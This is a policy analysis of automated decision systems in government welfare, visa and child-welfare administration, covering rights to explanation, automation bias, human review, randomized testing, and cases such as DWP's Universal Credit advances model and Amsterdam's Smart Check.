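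In September 2025 the Supreme Court reversed the lower courts and granted Civio access. The judges reasoned that when a program determines people's social rights, the public must be able to check how it works, and that the state's copyright did not outweigh that interest. They were also unconvinced by the security argument, noting that outside scrutiny can help find weaknesses.

The ruling gives organisations a strong argument for access to rule-based software. It is less useful for a learned model, because the code that runs a model can be a few generic lines that multiply weights by data. An agency that released only those lines would comply with an order for source code without revealing anything about how it fitted the weights. A request for a learned model should therefore also cover the weights, thresholds, variable definitions and test results, and the training data if privacy law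 allows.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

A court can order an agency to publish code for programmers, but most claimants need a different kind of explanation. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this need in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had rated the customer a poor risk. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

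The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to the customer's data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. The court said the purpose of this right is to let people express their view and contest the decision.

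A company that claims a trade secret still has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Idaho would have had to do the same under this rule.

The right depends on Article 22 of the GDPR and has the same limits, so it usually does not cover a model that only selects files. The EU AI Act separately gives people adversely affected by decisions based on most high-risk systems the right to learn what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. The Act does not cover rule-based software, so claimants affected by such software have to rely on the GDPR or on the ordinary duty to give reasons in their national law.

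### Testing counterfactual explanations

The court's suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation, which tells a person what would have had to be different for the result to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). The method is attractive because an agency can use it without disclosing the model.

Suppose a learned model holds back Dana's payment whenever it estimates at least a 50% chance of an overpayment. It starts at −2.5, adds 0.003 for each euro of difference between Dana's form and the tax record, and adds 0.6 because Dana moved home in the past year. With a difference of €700 the total is −2.5 + 2.1 + 0.6 = 0.2. In a logistic regression that is a probability of 55%, so the model holds back the payment. Any of these explanations would be true:

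| Explanation | Model's estimate in that case | Use to Dana |
|---|---|---|
| "If the difference had been under €633, we would have paid you" | Below 50% | Some: Dana can look for the cause of the difference |
| "If you had not moved home, we would have paid you" | 40% | None: Dana did move |
| "If the tax record had shown February's late wage in February, we would have paid you" | 13% | Decisive: Dana can send the payslips |

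If an agency chose the second explanation, it would still have told Dana how different data would have changed the result. Dana needs the third explanation, but the model cannot produce it because it has only the size of the difference, not the cause. Someone who understands payrolls would have to add it.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan described this freedom to choose in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). Whoever writes the explanation decides which facts to treat as changeable, often without knowing enough about the person's life to decide well. Similarly, Bordt, Finck and colleagues argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that different methods of dividing a score among its factors can give different accounts of the same decision, and that an organisation in a dispute can pick the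 one that suits it.

Despite these objections, the explanations can be useful. A counterfactual often reveals a data error, as when someone learns that a nonexistent second job caused a refusal. But an explanation of a model shows how it reached a result, and a person bringing a legal challenge needs a reason why the result is wrong. Dana can understand that moving home raised the score and still have no argument, because the statute does not mention moving home. An agency should therefore explain both why the model picked the file and which legal condition the official found that the person did not meet. If the agency cannot identify an unmet condition, it has no lawful ground to reduce the payment.

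An agency that uses counterfactuals can decide in advance that each one must concern a fact the person could dispute. It can also commit to listing every change to a single fact that would reverse the result, instead of choosing one, and to running each changed case through the live model to confirm the answer.

### Checking the notice against the statute

Software can help with the second explanation by checking whether the reasons in a notice justify the decision. Someone first writes the law's conditions as a program, as the researchers who tested Pennsylvania's benefits website did. The program then uses only the facts in the notice to check whether the decision follows from them, conflicts with them, or depends on a missing fact.

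Suppose the agency added to Dana's notice that the tax record shows a wage of €2,100 for March and that the limit is €1,500. Many readers would find this convincing, even though the law counts wages in the month when Dana earned them and the notice gives only the month of payment. The program would report that the month of earning is missing, and the agency could hold the notice until an official had checked the payslips. That would stop false debts before Dana and others whose wages were paid late had to appeal.

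Like the Pennsylvania test, this method depends on one person's reading of the law, so a second lawyer should code the same provisions independently. It can check that an official gave a reason for a discretionary decision, but it cannot assess whether the official used that discretion well. A program may misread the free text of old notices, but an agency can avoid this problem in new notices by producing them directly from the logged facts. The method also cannot verify those facts, so the notice would pass if the agency had recorded €2,100 as earned in March.

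An agency should also run the check on decisions that involve a learned model. If the only reason in the notice is a high risk score, the program will find no condition in the statute that the score satisfies. The official then has to find a legal ground in the file or let the payment continue.

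## Making human review effective

A notice check that sends a file back to an official helps only if the official examines it. Most agencies that use software in their decisions tell critics that a person always decides. A person also decided many of the Michigan fraud findings, and more than four in ten of those did not hold up. The cases and experiments below help show when people correct the computer's mistakes.

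### Mr D's visa

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes the case of "Mr D", who had settled in Australia with his family and applied for a protection visa, the kind given to refugees. He held a bridging visa, which let him stay and work while he waited. The Department of Home Affairs refused the protection visa, and he appealed to a tribunal.

The tribunal split the family's case. One division heard Mr D's appeal, set aside the refusal and sent his application back to the department to decide again. Three months later another division did the same for his wife. It said it had no jurisdiction over Mr D, because the first division had already dealt with his application.

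The department recorded the second ruling without that reason, so its system showed only that the tribunal had no jurisdiction over Mr D's appeal. A written rule ends a bridging visa if the person did not appeal in the way the law requires. In October 2023 the software applied the rule and cancelled his visa, although he had appealed lawfully and won.

Reading the tribunal's ruling would have exposed the mistake, and officials had several chances to do so:

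| What Mr D's side did | How the department responded |
|---|---|
| His lawyer sent the ruling and asked for a new bridging visa | It told him to apply again |
| He applied | It refused, because he supposedly had no valid visa application still open (he had one) |
| He applied a second time | It refused, because nobody had revoked the cancellation |
| He complained repeatedly, and the couple reported that they had no income | It replied that it could not review a decision once made, and that he should stop complaining about the matter |
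| He applied a third time | It granted the visa |

His employer had suspended him because of the cancellation, and the family went without its only income for more than two months. The department then told him that his visa status "has been corrected", but did not apologise or mention the government's compensation scheme.

These officials had no risk score to defer to, and the software was simple. The second refusal was factually correct, since the cancellation still stood. But the official asked whether anyone had revoked the cancellation, when they should have asked whether it had been lawful. The department could have determined this from papers it already held.

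The Ombudsman found that the department had acted unlawfully and unreasonably. The department agreed to all six recommendations, which included apologising, changing how it records tribunal rulings, and reviewing the safeguards on the automated process. One complaint cannot show how common such cases are, but it does suggest a minimum rule for any agency. When someone disputes an automated result, an official must check it against the original documents and have the power to undo it without requiring a new application.

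### What experiments show about following advice

Automation bias can lead a person to act on a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the computer did not flag it. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice from a system, often after seeing the system make a mistake. An official may be prone to either error, depending on the task.

Laboratory studies have mostly found that algorithmic advice has modest effects. *Man and machine*, a 2026 review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a 2019 experiment in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another 2019 experiment, people who received advice predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. Evidence from real courts is weaker. *Man and machine* cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational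 studies, more than half of which had a serious risk of bias.

People can also be selective about which advice they accept. In Dutch experiments from the early 2020s, participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But they accepted a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers did not find this pattern when they repeated the test with civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, perhaps because the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

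The European Commission's research centre ran a larger experiment in 2023, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The 1,411 participants were human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs applying for a job or a loan, and earned more if the chosen applicant performed well. One group of 460 decided alone. A second group, of 474, had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third group, of 477, had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans.

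The researchers warned the third group that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, but its members followed that model as readily as the second group followed the fair one. Professionals who decided alone had favoured women. Those who used the fair model showed no such preference, and those who used the generic model discriminated against women. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair model did not remove bias by nationality.

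Yet most participants paid little attention to the AI's advice. They chose the applicant a model clearly preferred only about 55% of the time, and they earned no more than people without AI. Biased advice can therefore shift results for whole groups even when each reviewer seems independent.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Participants asked for guidance on when to override the system and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. They were recruiters and bankers with only a few euros at stake, so officials deciding real claims may behave differently. Still, an agency should not assume that a warning in the training manual will protect people from discrimination.

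### Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups. The middle group could apply for the widest range of help, and the third got almost none. The software took some answers from existing records, and a caseworker entered 16 more during an interview. A secret formula then gave each answer a fixed number of points. The caseworker could accept the result without explanation but had to justify choosing a different group.

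Caseworkers changed fewer than 4% of the results, but this low rate is poor evidence that they trusted the software. In a government evaluation cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of job centres called the system useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. Instead of overriding a result, some caseworkers entered answers that would produce the group they wanted. The override statistics did not include these cases, and a model trained on those answers would have learned from data that staff had adjusted.

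*How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, argues that research on oversight has focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected the conditions in which caseworkers do the job. It identifies four kinds of influence on how they supervise the system: policy, the organisation, professional standards and the technology.

Caseworkers also could not detect some faults. The ministry had adjusted the formula so that about 60% of people would fall in the middle group and 20% in each of the others. It later changed the targets to 70% and 15%, which it expected to affect more than a tenth of the unemployed. A caseworker who knew a client well could see that the result was wrong for that client, but only someone with the formula and the totals could find that the ministry had set quotas.

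### Child welfare screeners who overrode faulty scores

The best evidence that review can work comes from an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a machine learning model that scored each report from 1 to 20. If the model predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, the screen labeled the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

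A fault then caused some database queries to return zeros, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with how staff had handled 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

| Reports after the launch | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Shown as mandatory | 66% |
| Shown as mandatory by mistake | 57% |
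| Score shown as 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Other reports with a shown score of 11–15 | About 30% |

Staff used the tool, investigating 71% of the reports that the correct score would have made mandatory, up from 58% of similar reports before the launch. But they also noticed many of the cases it had scored too low. Among investigated reports with a shown score of 11–15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score should have been higher, compared with 15% of the others.

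They were much less successful when the score was too high. Except in the highest range, they investigated overestimated reports about as often as correctly scored ones. Of the reports wrongly shown as mandatory, 57% still led to an investigation, which is a serious intrusion for a family. Erring this way may be reasonable when a child could be in danger. Reviewers at a benefit agency would instead need to be good at catching scores that are too high, because the agency's false alarms take money from people.

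One flaw in the comparison is that some scores differed only because information about the family had changed since the call, so the recalculated score was not always the one staff should have seen. The study is also old, and because it concerns numerical scores, it cannot show how well a referee would catch a mistake in a fluent draft ruling like Nevada's.

### What reviewers need in order to disagree

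The Allegheny workers had the original records, so they could still see a family's history when the model treated it as zero. They also had the information from the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access mattered most, along with the time to look and the workers' experience of deciding without a score. The researchers could not test these explanations separately. New staff who have always had a score may do worse, so an agency should train them on files without one.

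An official who reads only an AI summary of an interview does not see the record that would reveal a mistake in the summary. The software should open the source document at the relevant passage, and the agency should check how often officials read it.

An agency can calculate in advance how much time reviewers need. Suppose an official has 450 working minutes to handle 60 flags, of which 40 are false. Confirming a flag takes 5 minutes. Clearing one takes 20, because the official has to phone an employer and write down a reason. Handling all 60 correctly would take 20 × 5 + 40 × 20 = 900 minutes. To finish in 450, the official can clear only 10 and must confirm the rest, so 30 people with correct claims lose money however careful the official is. The agency needs either two officials or half as many flags.

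The official also needs the power to change the result. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines human intervention as requiring both the competence and the authority to change an output. Australia's aged care assessors could not replace the funding level the tool assigned, so their role did not meet that definition.

Giving reviewers the authority to override a system does little good if using that authority is burdensome. The Polish rule required a justification only for disagreement, which made agreement the easy choice. An agency can ask for a short reason either way, and it should not rank staff by how often they override. A small burden does not always stop people, since the Allegheny workers refused many mandatory investigations even though they needed a supervisor's approval. But those workers had years of experience deciding without the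 tool.

The logic of recording the official's own judgement before showing the score is good, but the evidence for it is thinner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public, uses this order. Participants classified an aircraft as friendly or enemy, saw advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and then kept or changed their answer. An agency that copies the design can count how often advice changes a right answer to a wrong one, and how often it does the reverse. The extra step takes time, and some officials may cling to their first answer. Where a model only selects files, a simpler option is to hide the score, as Britain's benefits department does.

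### Measuring whether review works

Agencies often report how frequently officials override the computer. That figure reveals little without knowing which cases they overrode. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. This measure also counts agreement with good advice. In the invented example below, a model is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and two offices each override it 20 times:

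| Office | Wrong advice overridden | Good advice overridden | Final wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| North | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| South | 4 | 16 | 32 |

The North and South offices both agree with the model 80% of the time. Review in North removes more than half of the errors, while review in South makes the results worse than they would be without a reviewer.

An agency can find out which office it resembles by mixing closed files with known answers into the normal workload, including some with wrong advice, and ensuring that the results cannot affect a real person's payment. With 100 wrong-advice files, the margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points. The agency can then use the measured share of false flags that officials fail to clear, instead of an assumed one, as k in the formula for wrongful cuts. It should repeat the test after the novelty has worn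 off. It should also tell officials their own results, which the professionals in the Commission's experiment had wanted.

### Can a review requirement do harm?

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies legitimise faulty algorithms anyway. An agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the official who signs the decision. The signature may also exempt the decision from the strictest legal limits, as happens under the British rules on automated decisions. If something goes wrong, the official is the obvious person to blame, even with 60 flags to clear and no access to the formula. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both for public review before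 adopting the algorithm.

Still, removing human reviewers can be worse than keeping them. If Allegheny County had let its software decide, every miscalculated score would have taken effect. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore see their results as a warning against full automation. *Better together* treats human oversight as a means to fairness under the EU AI Act, but acknowledges doubts about whether that oversight can be meaningful.

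AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses law professor Adam Samaha's view that rubber-stamping can sometimes produce decent decisions at a tolerable cost when officials are overworked. That may be true if the model's recommendations are very good. But then the quality comes from the model, and the agency should call the decision automated and give people the rights that apply to automated decisions.

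The Allegheny evidence seems to give agencies good reason to retain officials who can catch errors. Green's argument also seems right, so an agency should count their review as a safeguard only to the extent that it has measured the effect. Review by officials as unreliable as South's does not justify using a weak model.

### The duty to inquire in English law

English public law offers a way to challenge an official who signs without checking, because officials have a duty to inquire. That duty comes from the *Tameside* case of the 1970s. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to abolish them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. Lord Diplock asked whether the education secretary had put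 the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers.

Mr D's case arose in Australia, so this English duty did not apply, but the two questions fit the case closely. The official who made the second refusal asked the wrong question, and nobody took the small step of reading the tribunal's ruling.

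Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the authority's duty to inquire should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much the authority must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the recommendation. On this view, an official who uses a tool to find a payslip and then reads the payslip needs to know little about the tool, but one who refuses a benefit mainly because of a risk score needs to know how often that score is wrong for similar claims.

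An individual official cannot test a model, but the public authority can, and it is legally responsible. It could give every reviewer a page listing the model's precision, the groups and situations in which it performs badly, and the date of the last test. If the authority does not have this information, a claimant has a good argument that it could not rationally have relied on the score.

The argument would still be hard to win. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the court held that the authority decides what to investigate, and that judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. A claimant must therefore show more than that a further check would have been sensible. However, the Court of Appeal said in *Balajigari* (2019) that the wider an official's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

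The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that the existing standard is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer scrutiny where it threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because a decision-maker who relies heavily on a system needs information about its reliability to decide rationally. Craig's approach would probably help claimants more, since a judge who looks closely is more likely to ask for the test results.

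Courts have yet to settle much of this. Sinclair's *Struggling to combat the code* (2025) lists among the open questions whether an administrative decision requires human thought at all, and how far judges should defer to an AI model's predictions. The Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) examines two British tools that summarise asylum interviews and search policy documents. It criticises the lack of any adequate assessment of how the tools affect the quality of decisions or whether they discriminate. Under Huq's reading of *Tameside*, failing to assess the tools adequately could make a refusal unlawful even if an official had signed it in good faith.

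The duty is also hard to enforce in practice, because a claimant must first discover that a model was involved and then find the money and time for a court case. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, warns that people are often unaware that AI has affected them, and that patchy regulation leaves some without redress. If an agency recorded what each reviewer saw, and for how long, both the claimant and the agency would have the evidence they need in such a case.

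## Testing against a random sample and auditing from outside

A reviewer can rely on test results only if the agency has tested the model on live cases. Old files are not enough, because claimants and rules change and nobody checked many of the old claims.

### How to run the trial

For the first few weeks, the model scores each new case and the agency stores the score, but no official sees it and it does not affect the claimant. The agency then knows how many cases the model would flag and whether it has enough staff to check them.

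Next, the agency draws a random control group from all the cases, including those with low scores, and mixes it with the flagged cases. Officials review every file the same way, with the same document requests and deadlines. The files don't show the score or how the case was selected, because an official who knows that the model flagged a case may look harder for a fault. If the agency already uses written rules to choose cases, their selections should form a third group, because the agency needs to know whether the model does better than those rules as well as better than chance.

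It is often cheaper to sample high and low scores separately. Suppose a model marks 500 of 10,000 requests as high risk, and officials check 200 from each side of the threshold:

| Invented sample | Requests | Checked | Wrong | Rate | Estimated wrong requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 500 | 200 | 60 | 30% | 150 |
| Low score | 9,500 | 200 | 16 | 8% | 760 |

The agency has to weight each rate by the size of its group. Random selection would find 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 8% = 9.1%, so the model is 3.3 times as good as chance. Pooling the 400 files without weighting them would give 19% and make the model look only 1.6 times as good. Pooling equal halves can never give a ratio above 2, because half of the pool is the model's own selections.

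This model is 3.3 times as good as chance but still misses five in six of the wrong requests. The number it misses could be anywhere from about 400 to 1,100, so extra reviewing time is best spent on requests with low scores.

For each group of claimants, the agency should also measure the burden on people whose claims were correct: how many the model flagged, how long they waited, what they had to send in, and how many lost money that the agency later restored. A group that makes up a tenth of the cases would have only about 20 files in a sample of 200. If the measured rate were 30%, the margin of error would be 20 percentage points, so the agency has to draw extra files from smaller groups.

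The agency should write down its stopping rules before the first result arrives, when nobody yet has a stake in the outcome. In this invented trial, it might agree to withdraw the model if, after 1,000 reviews, the model's precision is less than ten points above that of the existing rules. It might also withdraw the model if one in twenty people with correct claims waits more than five working days, or if the model flags correct claims from one group more than 1.5 times as often as those from another and one attempt to fix this fails. Someone outside the team that built the model should have the power to switch it off. The agency should also fix the dates on which it will judge the model's accuracy, because a team that checks every week and stops when the results are good will sometimes stop on results that are good only by chance. Serious harm to claimants is a reason to stop at any time.

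### Britain's Universal Credit advances model

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot wait for the first payment can ask for an advance and repay it later. In 2024–25 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion.

Since May 2022, DWP has used a learned model to score these requests for fraud risk, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error*, a report by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending. DWP holds any request that scores above the threshold until a caseworker has reviewed it. Caseworkers receive a mix of high-risk requests and control cases, without seeing the score or knowing whether the model referred the case. Few of the agencies described so far have done this much.

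DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective as a control group at finding fraudulent requests. The control group combines random samples of low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If the two samples were the same size and pooled without weights, the ratio could not exceed 2. DWP must therefore have weighted the results or used a different mix, but it does not explain which.

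The ratio alone also doesn't give the model's precision. If caseworkers refuse 2% of control cases, the precision is about 6%, and if they refuse 20%, it is 58%. DWP has published neither the control group's refusal rate nor the model's precision. It estimates that fraud and error in advances for 2024–25 came to between nothing and £60 million, or at most 7.5% of the money paid. If the control group's refusal rate is no higher than that, the model's precision is at most about 22%, and at least about 78% of the requests it holds back are legitimate. The 22% is a rough ceiling, since fraud may make up a different share of requests than of money.

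DWP counts a referral as correct if a caseworker refuses the advance. Calling these claims "fraudulent" overstates what a refusal shows, because some people may have been refused only for failing to produce the right proof. Michigan's unemployment agency made a much cruder version of the same assumption when it treated failure to respond as fraud.

### What the model saved

The NAO reports that the model saved an estimated £4.4 million over the three years to March 2025. DWP could not say what the model cost because it does not separate that from its other spending on data analysis. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from DWP's most senior official to the parliamentary committee that examines public spending, puts the saving at under £5.0 million, from about 7,000 requests that caseworkers rejected. They rejected about 2,300 requests a year, or about one for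 every 600 advances paid.

DWP says that the model contributed to more than halving advances fraud. The NAO had reported about 100,000 fraudulent advances over 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million, before DWP tightened its controls. For 2021–22, which ended before the model went live, DWP estimated the fraud at £20 million to £85 million. Its estimate for 2024–25, nothing to £60 million, overlaps with that range. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from other controls, and Schofield's letter credits the controls as a whole.

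Schofield also told the committee that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent. DWP may not need a separate programme, because it can estimate the overall fraud rate from its control group, as in the invented sample, if the group is large enough and DWP knows what fraction of high-risk and low-risk requests goes into it.

People whom caseworkers cleared waited a median of one day for their money, while people whose requests were not held back by any control were paid the same day. DWP considers this delay minimal. But the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and these may include people with no money for food. DWP could settle the question by publishing how long the slowest 5% waited.

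### Which claimants the model referred

DWP compared how often the model referred each group with how often caseworkers then refused the advance. The first two columns of figures below show DWP's results relative to a comparison group (for age, people aged 35 to 44). The last column is an estimate of how often people were referred and then cleared, assuming that caseworkers refuse 20% of referrals in the comparison group.

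| Group | Referral | Refusal after referral | Referred and then cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.6 |
| Aged 25–34 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.1 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.4 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 3.1 |
| Non-UK nationals, against UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 |
| Couples, against single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| Reported an illness, against those who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.4 |

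The model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as the comparison group, and was right about them much less often. For people aged 66 and over, the referral ratio was 49, but they were only 0.1% of the sample, and DWP warns against drawing strong conclusions from that ratio.

The results for non-UK nationals are harder to judge. Among people who had done nothing wrong, non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as UK nationals to have to prove it. Caseworkers confirmed referrals about as often for both groups, so a defender of the model can say that a referral means the same thing for each. But as the NAO points out, people who are referred must find and supply extra evidence, and this work falls most heavily on the groups that the model refers too often.

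DWP calls a result good when the two ratios move in the same direction. Couples pass by that standard because both their ratios are below 1. But the model referred couples almost as often as single people, while caseworkers refused them only a quarter as often. Checking direction alone misses this difference, so an agency should compare the sizes of the ratios and, ideally, the share of correct requests that the model holds back in each group.

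DWP could test only one of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law, which was age. Questions about the others are optional for claimants, and DWP analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people have answered. Nationality, illness and being in a couple are not protected characteristics as such, and DWP warns that they cannot stand in for race, disability or marriage.

### The department's defence and its critics

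DWP concluded that concerns about discrimination were minimal and that it was reasonable to keep the model running. It argues that a person makes every decision, that a refused claimant can ask again, and that refusing an advance does not decide the main claim. It also argues that the model spares most people a check, because it holds back some requests, whereas DWP used to require every applicant to attend an appointment before it paid an advance. DWP promised to retrain the model to reduce the gaps by age and nationality.

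The comparison with universal appointments is fair, but it supports any method of choosing whom to check, including a short list of written rules. DWP has not published anything that compares the model with its other fraud controls.

*What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, who says that the small saving "raises questions about the proportionality of that tool". Amnesty International told the parliamentary committee that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination, while using the lack of data as an excuse. The 70% rule is statistically sensible, since people who decline to answer may differ from those who answer, but it is a poor reason to stop there. DWP could survey a random sample of a few thousand claimants, assure them that their answers will not affect their claims,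 and follow up those who don't reply.

### What has happened since

NAO's *Report on Accounts* (2026), published with DWP's accounts in July, shows that overpayments across Universal Credit as a whole fell from 9.7% of spending to 8.5%, the lowest rate since the benefit's full introduction. Most of the fall came from less fraud over earnings, which the advances model doesn't look for, so the fall is not evidence that the model works. The auditor still qualified the accounts over fraud and error, for the 38th year in a row.

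According to Trendall, DWP had planned to publish an assessment of the model's effectiveness in 2026, with details of the retraining. The permanent secretary wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about it on 10 July, and the committee released the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) in September. Judging the retrained model from that assessment would require the same ratios as in 2025, the precision behind them, and the design of the control group.

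In October an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many referrals DWP had upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister replied that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The advances model refers requests to caseworkers for review, so the answer may be literally true, but it gave the MP no figures about the model.

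### Targeted Case Review

DWP is now testing a model on a much larger programme. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the model would help identify existing claims for Targeted Case Review and that staff would make all the decisions.

The NAO's 2025 report describes how these reviews worked without it. DWP picked most cases using simple written rules and some at random. An agent asked the claimant for evidence, usually with a two-week deadline, and then interviewed them by telephone. DWP could suspend payments to people who missed the deadline. In 2024–25 agents completed 924,000 reviews and found something wrong in about 20%, so roughly 740,000 were of correct claims.

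DWP's annual random sample of Universal Credit found errors in 24% of claims that year, so targeted selection seems to have done worse than chance. DWP reasonably objects that the figures are not comparable because the random sample counts any error of 10p or more, while the reviews look for larger ones. Elsewhere, DWP has said that targeting finds about 12 percentage points more error. DWP could settle the matter by publishing the results of the random cases inside the review programme next to those of the cases picked by rules.

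A good model could spare many people a review, but only if DWP then does fewer reviews. At a precision of 40%, agents would find the same 185,000 or so incorrect claims in about 460,000 reviews, and the number of people reviewed despite having correct claims would fall from 740,000 to about 280,000. If DWP kept doing 924,000 reviews, more than half a million people with correct claims would still go through one each year.

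The trial therefore needs three groups, one selected by the model, one by the current rules and one at random, and the agents must not know which is which. DWP has some of the habits this requires. The NAO says in *DWP's approach to innovation*, published in October 2026, that the department pilots new ideas before expanding them but should apply good practice more consistently.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

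Amsterdam abandoned a model called Smart Check because of the results of a live pilot. The city had wanted the model to take over from caseworkers the job of choosing which welfare applications to send to investigators. Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw access to the project, and they published their account in 2025.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each characteristic, so that staff can see how much each contributes to a score. It used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and previous applications for benefits. The team left out nationality, gender and age, and avoided obvious stand-ins such as postcodes. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations.

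In tests on the old data, the model still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. The team then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to cases in which investigators had found errors by applicants with a non-Western nationality and more weight to such cases among applicants with a Western one. After that, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the old data were about equally likely to be wrongly flagged.

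In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 new applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that were actually wrong. The bias had also returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch nationals and women now more likely to be wrongly flagged. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had opposed the project. The city dropped Smart Check late that year, after spending about €500,000 plus €35,000 on consultants, and caseworkers went back to choosing the files.

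Reweighting corrects a model for the sample on which the team measured the bias. Suppose old records overstate one group's errors by a factor of two, and the team halves that group's weight to compensate. If new applications do not show the same distortion, the other group gets too many flags. A pilot of 1,600 cases also contains few wrong flags in each group, so differences between the groups may be due to chance, and the team cannot detect either problem from old data.

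Amsterdam compared its model with the caseworkers it was meant to replace, so it learned how the model performed relative to them, which DWP's comparison with random selection cannot show. Amsterdam was also willing to stop its pilot. The money it lost was small compared with the cost of repairing a scheme like Robodebt, so a failed pilot looks like a good use of public money.

### What outside audits found and what changed

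Most agencies won't publish a trial that embarrasses them, so somebody outside has to be able to check. The cases so far give an idea of what each kind of auditor can do:

| Auditor | What it found | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Audit office: NAO on the advances model | Small savings, unknown costs, extra burden on some groups | Parliament questioned officials and got new figures; the model stayed |
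| Ombudsman: Australian benefit cancellations | 964 people unlawfully cut off; compensation too narrow | The department accepted the recommendations addressed to it |
| Data regulator: Dutch childcare benefits | Unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality | A fine, but the department had already removed the indicator |
| Inspectorate: Dutch probation | Swapped formulas and a wrong weight | The service suspended the tool |
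| Journalists: Rotterdam's welfare model | An inaccurate and discriminatory model | The city had already paused it after an earlier audit |
| Monitoring body: advances model | Adequate safeguards | Nothing |

This list covers only known cases, so it cannot show which type of auditor works best on average. Access to the system seems to matter more than the type of auditor. The Dutch inspectors had the source code, and the reporters in Rotterdam had the model. Australia's Ombudsman, however, had to rely partly on misleading accounts from officials when it examined Robodebt in 2017.

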